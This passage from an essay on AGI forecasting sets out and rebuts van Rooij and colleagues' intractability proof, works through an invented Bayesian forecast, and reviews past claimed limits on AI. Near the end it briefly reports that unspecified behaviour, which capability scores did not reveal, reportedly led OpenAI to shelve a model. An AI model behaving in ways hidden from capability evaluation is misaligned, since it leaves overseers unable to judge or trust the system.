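Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments are about learnability. LeCun's is an example. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so a language model could in principle contain a world model. It is still uncertain whether training on text would produce one. Experiments can help answer that, and so far the results differ from case to case, as with the Othello and orbit networks.

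### An attempted proof

The most ambitious learnability argument is a mathematical proof. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any machine-learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. The only fixed limit is the size of the program she produces.

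Her program doesn't have to be good. It only has to meet this condition, and her method only has to produce such a program some of the time:

Chance of human-like behaviour ≥ (human-like behaviours ÷ possible behaviours) + ε

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might plausibly choose any of ten. A program that picked at random would look human 1% of the time, and hers might pass by looking human 1.1% of the time. The margin over chance, ε, may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too quickly. If it takes n bits to describe a situation, ε must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

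Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. They prove that it is intractable, which means that the time or data required grows so quickly with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough. Their proof is a reduction, a standard technique for showing that one problem is at least as hard as another.

The other problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program can predict every label, or no program of that size can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable, given standard assumptions. The proof then goes as follows:

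1. Suppose that some fast method could solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the data from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the inputs as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because nothing in between is allowed. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
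5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So no fast method can solve AI-by-Learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that the mind works by computation and that a program for human-like AI exists in principle, but argue that no engineer can find it by learning from data. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but fails in an enormous number of situations. They also reject building the mind one ability at a time, since a quick way to build the parts and join them would be a quick way to build the whole.

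### What the proof leaves out

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr. Ingenia's task is to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives her method data that may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on arbitrary strings of zeros and ones. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known something close to this since the 1980s.

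Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players, for example, almost always make legal moves. To support their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning is still intractable when the data have this kind of structure.

Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work if "human behaviour" were replaced with any other subject. It would show that no machine can learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although machines learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which takes only a simple average. Since machines can do both, the proof must contain a mistake.

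One could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For instance, people can use pen and paper to follow procedures, such as encryption, that are designed so that nobody can work backwards from the results. But if the key is secret, people couldn't predict the output either, so failing to predict it is no sign of poor intelligence. If the procedure is known, the training data may well include a program that carries it out. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a repair is impossible, but any repair will need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

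Existing language models are also a problem for the stronger conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's very low standard. But language models correctly predict the next word of human writing far more often than chance, which is the kind of task the standard describes. Van Rooij and colleagues could consistently reply that the theorem is about what happens as situations become increasingly complicated, but then we can't tell from the theorem how complicated a situation must be before a particular model fails.

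The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes this objection to complexity theory in general, arguing that its results mainly concern exact, fully general solutions to problems of ever-increasing size and have no practical bearing on what AI can do. The point about size applies to the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues, but the objection is only partly fair to them because their theorem allows random methods and very poor approximations.

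Van Rooij and colleagues also wanted to refute the claim that AGI is inevitable if companies keep going as they are. Guerzhoy accepts the weaker conclusion that nobody has proved this claim. But few forecasts depend on it, because a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by some date is not calling it inevitable.

### How doubt enters a forecast

Without a proof either way, a forecaster has to put a probability on whether present methods are sufficient. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if present methods are sufficient, and a 5% chance if they are not. Then:

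Chance by 2030 = (chance sufficient × 50%) + (chance insufficient × 5%)

If the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% when present methods are sufficient and 5% when they are not, someone who thinks they are 60% likely to be sufficient gets an overall chance of (0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 5%) = 32%. Someone who thinks they are 20% likely to be sufficient gets (0.2 × 50%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 14%. The first forecast is more than twice the second, even if the two people agree about everything else, including how fast scores are rising.

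New evidence about foundations would change the forecast by changing the chance that present methods are sufficient. Suppose experimenters found in the largest models the kind of tangled structure Kumar and colleagues found in their trained skull network, and that this result was twice as likely if present methods were insufficient as if they were sufficient. Someone who initially gave present methods a 60% chance of being sufficient, or odds of 3 to 2, would move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. Their forecast for 2030 would fall from 32% to 24%, a noticeable change but smaller than the difference between the two people above.

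The result also depends on how long a new method would take to find, as a few other invented figures show.

| Chance of AGI if present methods are sufficient | Chance if they are insufficient | Forecast at 60% sufficient | Forecast at 20% sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2030 | 5% by 2030 | 32% | 14% |
| 50% by 2030 | 30% by 2030 | 42% | 34% |
| 90% by 2050 | 70% by 2050 | 82% | 74% |

Doubts about present methods matter most for early dates, and only if a replacement would take a long time. In the second and third rows, the two forecasts are just eight points apart. Byrnes, an extreme case, is almost certain that language models are insufficient, but his range of 5 to 25 years still overlaps the forecasts of many people who disagree with him.

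Current models might also help find the replacement. Byrnes expected them to be useful research tools, but not fundamentally different from earlier ones such as software libraries. That now seems less likely to hold, since his example of a famous problem that remained unsolved despite a large prize was the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have since proved. But success in mathematics may not carry over to this search, because a computer can check a proof, whereas finding out whether a new learning method leads to AGI requires training systems with it.

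Forecasters should be careful not to count the same doubt twice. A researcher who gave AI Impacts a date of 2042 had presumably already allowed for the possibility that present methods would stall. A date extrapolated from time horizons may reflect much less of this doubt, because the calculation assumes that the trend will lead to the abilities AGI needs.

Only some disputes about foundations affect this calculation. Whether present methods can produce understanding, meaning a compact model that works in new situations, clearly affects the chance that they are sufficient. A dispute about the concept changes what is being forecast, so the 50% and the 5% would have to change too. Whether a system is conscious does not affect the date if AGI is defined only by what the system can do.

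### The record of claimed ceilings

People who think present methods are sufficient can point to a long list of limits that machines later passed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, with one layer of adjustable weights, can't compute some very basic functions. They suspected, wrongly, that adding layers wouldn't help much. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an effective way to train networks with several layers, which can compute those functions.

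In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. In 2020 Bender and Koller illustrated the limits of learning from text by showing that GPT-2 couldn't sensibly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year, could add two-digit numbers. In 2022 LeCun claimed that a language model couldn't learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, and within a year a model answered such a question correctly.

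This list leaves out the sceptics who were right. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that programmers would never capture common sense in explicit rules. Researchers spent decades trying, and today's systems learn from data instead. Optimists have also been wrong. In 1957, as van Rooij and colleagues recall, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Nearly seventy years later, people still disagree about whether that has happened.

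Machines passed these limits in different ways. GPT-3 improved at arithmetic mainly because it was a much larger version of the same kind of model, as believers in scaling would predict. But overcoming the limits on simple networks took a different training method, and Dreyfus's objection lost its force only when researchers gave up the approach he was criticising. The record is therefore good evidence against the claim that no machine will ever do a particular task, but weaker evidence against the claim that the present method will stall, which is the one that affects forecasts.

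Versions of the foundations argument that predict specific failures have fared worst. If someone says that a system trained mostly on text can't do something, others can test the claim and may later find it false. The argument about continual learning has fared better, because GPT-5 had no lasting memory, though the record gives some reason to expect that researchers will eventually fix this. New capabilities don't refute Searle's argument, since he never predicted that his room would give a wrong answer. They also don't show which tasks "AGI" should cover or whether a system's goals are good, so arguments about the term's meaning and about values still stand.

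### If only the effects matter

Someone could accept that current systems understand nothing and still argue that this makes no practical difference. If a program can do an accountant's work, her employer saves the same amount whether or not the program knows what a debt is. A government worried about jobs or weapons needs to know what systems can do and when.

This is a good answer to Searle, and to anyone who says that AGI requires consciousness, as long as the question is about effects on the world. It is less effective against people who use "understanding" in the more modest sense. Two networks can give identical answers today and behave very differently after a small change, as the two skulls did. An employer whose program has a poor model of tax law may discover this only when the law changes. Because nobody can test every situation in advance, a system's effects depend partly on its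 internal workings.

The reply does not answer concerns about goals. If Bostrom is right that intelligence can serve almost any goal, two systems with equal scores could have opposite effects. Capability scores would not have revealed the behaviour that reportedly led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A government therefore can't judge what to expect from a system by its capability alone, though this doesn't show that a system needs good goals to count as AGI.

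Arguments about the concept of AGI mostly stop mattering in practice, since renaming a system doesn't change what it does. They still matter when something depends on the name, such as a contract that ends when a company builds AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would add that a definition influences what companies try to build. A company that aims to outperform people at economically valuable work may never try to build a machine that is good at work nobody pays for.
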